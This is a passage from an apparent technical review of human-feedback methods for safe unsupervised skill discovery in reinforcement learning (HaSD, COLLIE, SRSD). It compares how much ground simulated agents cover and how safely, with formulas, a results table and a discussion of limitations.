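HaSD lost only a little reach, partly because the simulated person preferred trajectories that travelled as far as possible while avoiding unsafe areas. A person who cared only about safety might have produced a more cautious set of skills. With only 40 answers, HaSD was about as unsafe as LSD. The researchers also trained a reward model on 1,400 of their own judgements, which took an hour to collect, and got results similar to those with simulated feedback.

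### Labels that spread to nearby states

COLLIE needs less feedback because it uses METRA's latent space to extend each label to similar states. A person labels short segments of behaviour as bad, neutral or good. For any state s, the method finds the latent distances $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, and calculates a weight:

$$w(s)=\frac{e^{-d_1}+2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0}+e^{-d_1}+e^{-d_2}}$$

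COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by a weight based on a state's distances to examples labelled bad, neutral and good, without training a separate classifier. A state right next to a bad example, three units from a neutral one and five from a good one has a weight of 0.06. If the distances to the bad and good examples are swapped, the weight is 1.94. COLLIE mainly selects segments for labelling that differ from those already labelled.

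Luan and colleagues tested COLLIE with 40 labels on an ant in an area with four large holes. They report the share of visited squares that were safe, and the number of safe squares minus the number of hazardous ones. The approximate counts below follow from the averages of these two figures, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Method | Squares visited | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| METRA, no guidance | 2,390 | 1,780 | 600 |
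| DoDont, trained on feedback collected along the way | 1,710 | 1,420 | 290 |
| COLLIE | 1,420 | 1,280 | 130 |
| COLLIE with perfect guidance | 1,320 | 1,310 | 10 |

COLLIE visited 78% fewer hazardous squares than METRA, but also 28% fewer safe ones. Labelling errors explain little of the drop in safe squares, because it was almost as large with perfect guidance. Luan and colleagues trace it to "dead zones" behind the holes. METRA rewards movement in the direction of z, so once a skill has gone round a hole, it earns more by continuing in that direction than by turning in behind the hole. Increasing z from two dimensions to four did not help. Luan and colleagues suggest combining the method with an explicit exploration reward.

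The loss in coverage depends on the shape of the forbidden area. In another test, the ant had to stay inside a circle with a radius of 20 units. By the same calculation, it covered about 660 safe squares with perfect guidance, 570 with METRA and 470 with COLLIE. Perfect guidance beat METRA because the ant no longer spent most of its time outside the circle. In a third test, with a simulated car among hazards, only 37% of the squares visited were safe even with perfect guidance, so a correct signal does not guarantee safe skills.

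Most of the labels came from a program that knew the rules. When people supplied the 40 labels for the circle test, the score was almost the same, 361 compared with 362.

### Labels for kinds of behaviour

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* presents SRSD, a method in which people label each segment by the kind of behaviour it shows, such as running or jumping, or as irrelevant, rather than just as good or bad. A network learns to predict these labels. The skills are divided equally among the kinds, and each skill earns reward when the network classifies its behaviour as the assigned kind. The full reward also includes state entropy and a term that keeps the skills distinguishable.

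Named categories preserve variety that a single preference can suppress. In a round room divided into 2 to 16 target sectors, skills trained on preferences missed some sectors when there were four or more, while SRSD's skills covered them far more evenly. On simulated robots, SRSD also generally did better than methods without human feedback. However, the relevant categories in those tests were the downstream tasks themselves, so the agent learned from the feedback what it would later have to do.

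The drawback is that anything outside the chosen categories counts as irrelevant, whether it is dangerous or simply unforeseen. This can exclude most of what an agent does. When the program chose segments at random, only 15% of the quadruped's segments and 2% of the hopper's fitted a relevant category. A better way of choosing segments raised the share above half. In a small test with real feedback, the researchers gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. Their labels differed from the simulated ones 30% of the time, although the resulting skills looked similar.

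HaSD, COLLIE and SRSD all begin with a period of unguided exploration, because people cannot judge behaviour that the agent has not yet shown. In COLLIE's tests, this period lasted 2,000 rounds of eight episodes, so the ant ran 16,000 episodes before it received any human feedback that the holes were bad. This does no damage in a simulator, but for a real robot without resets, the first fall into a hole could end training.
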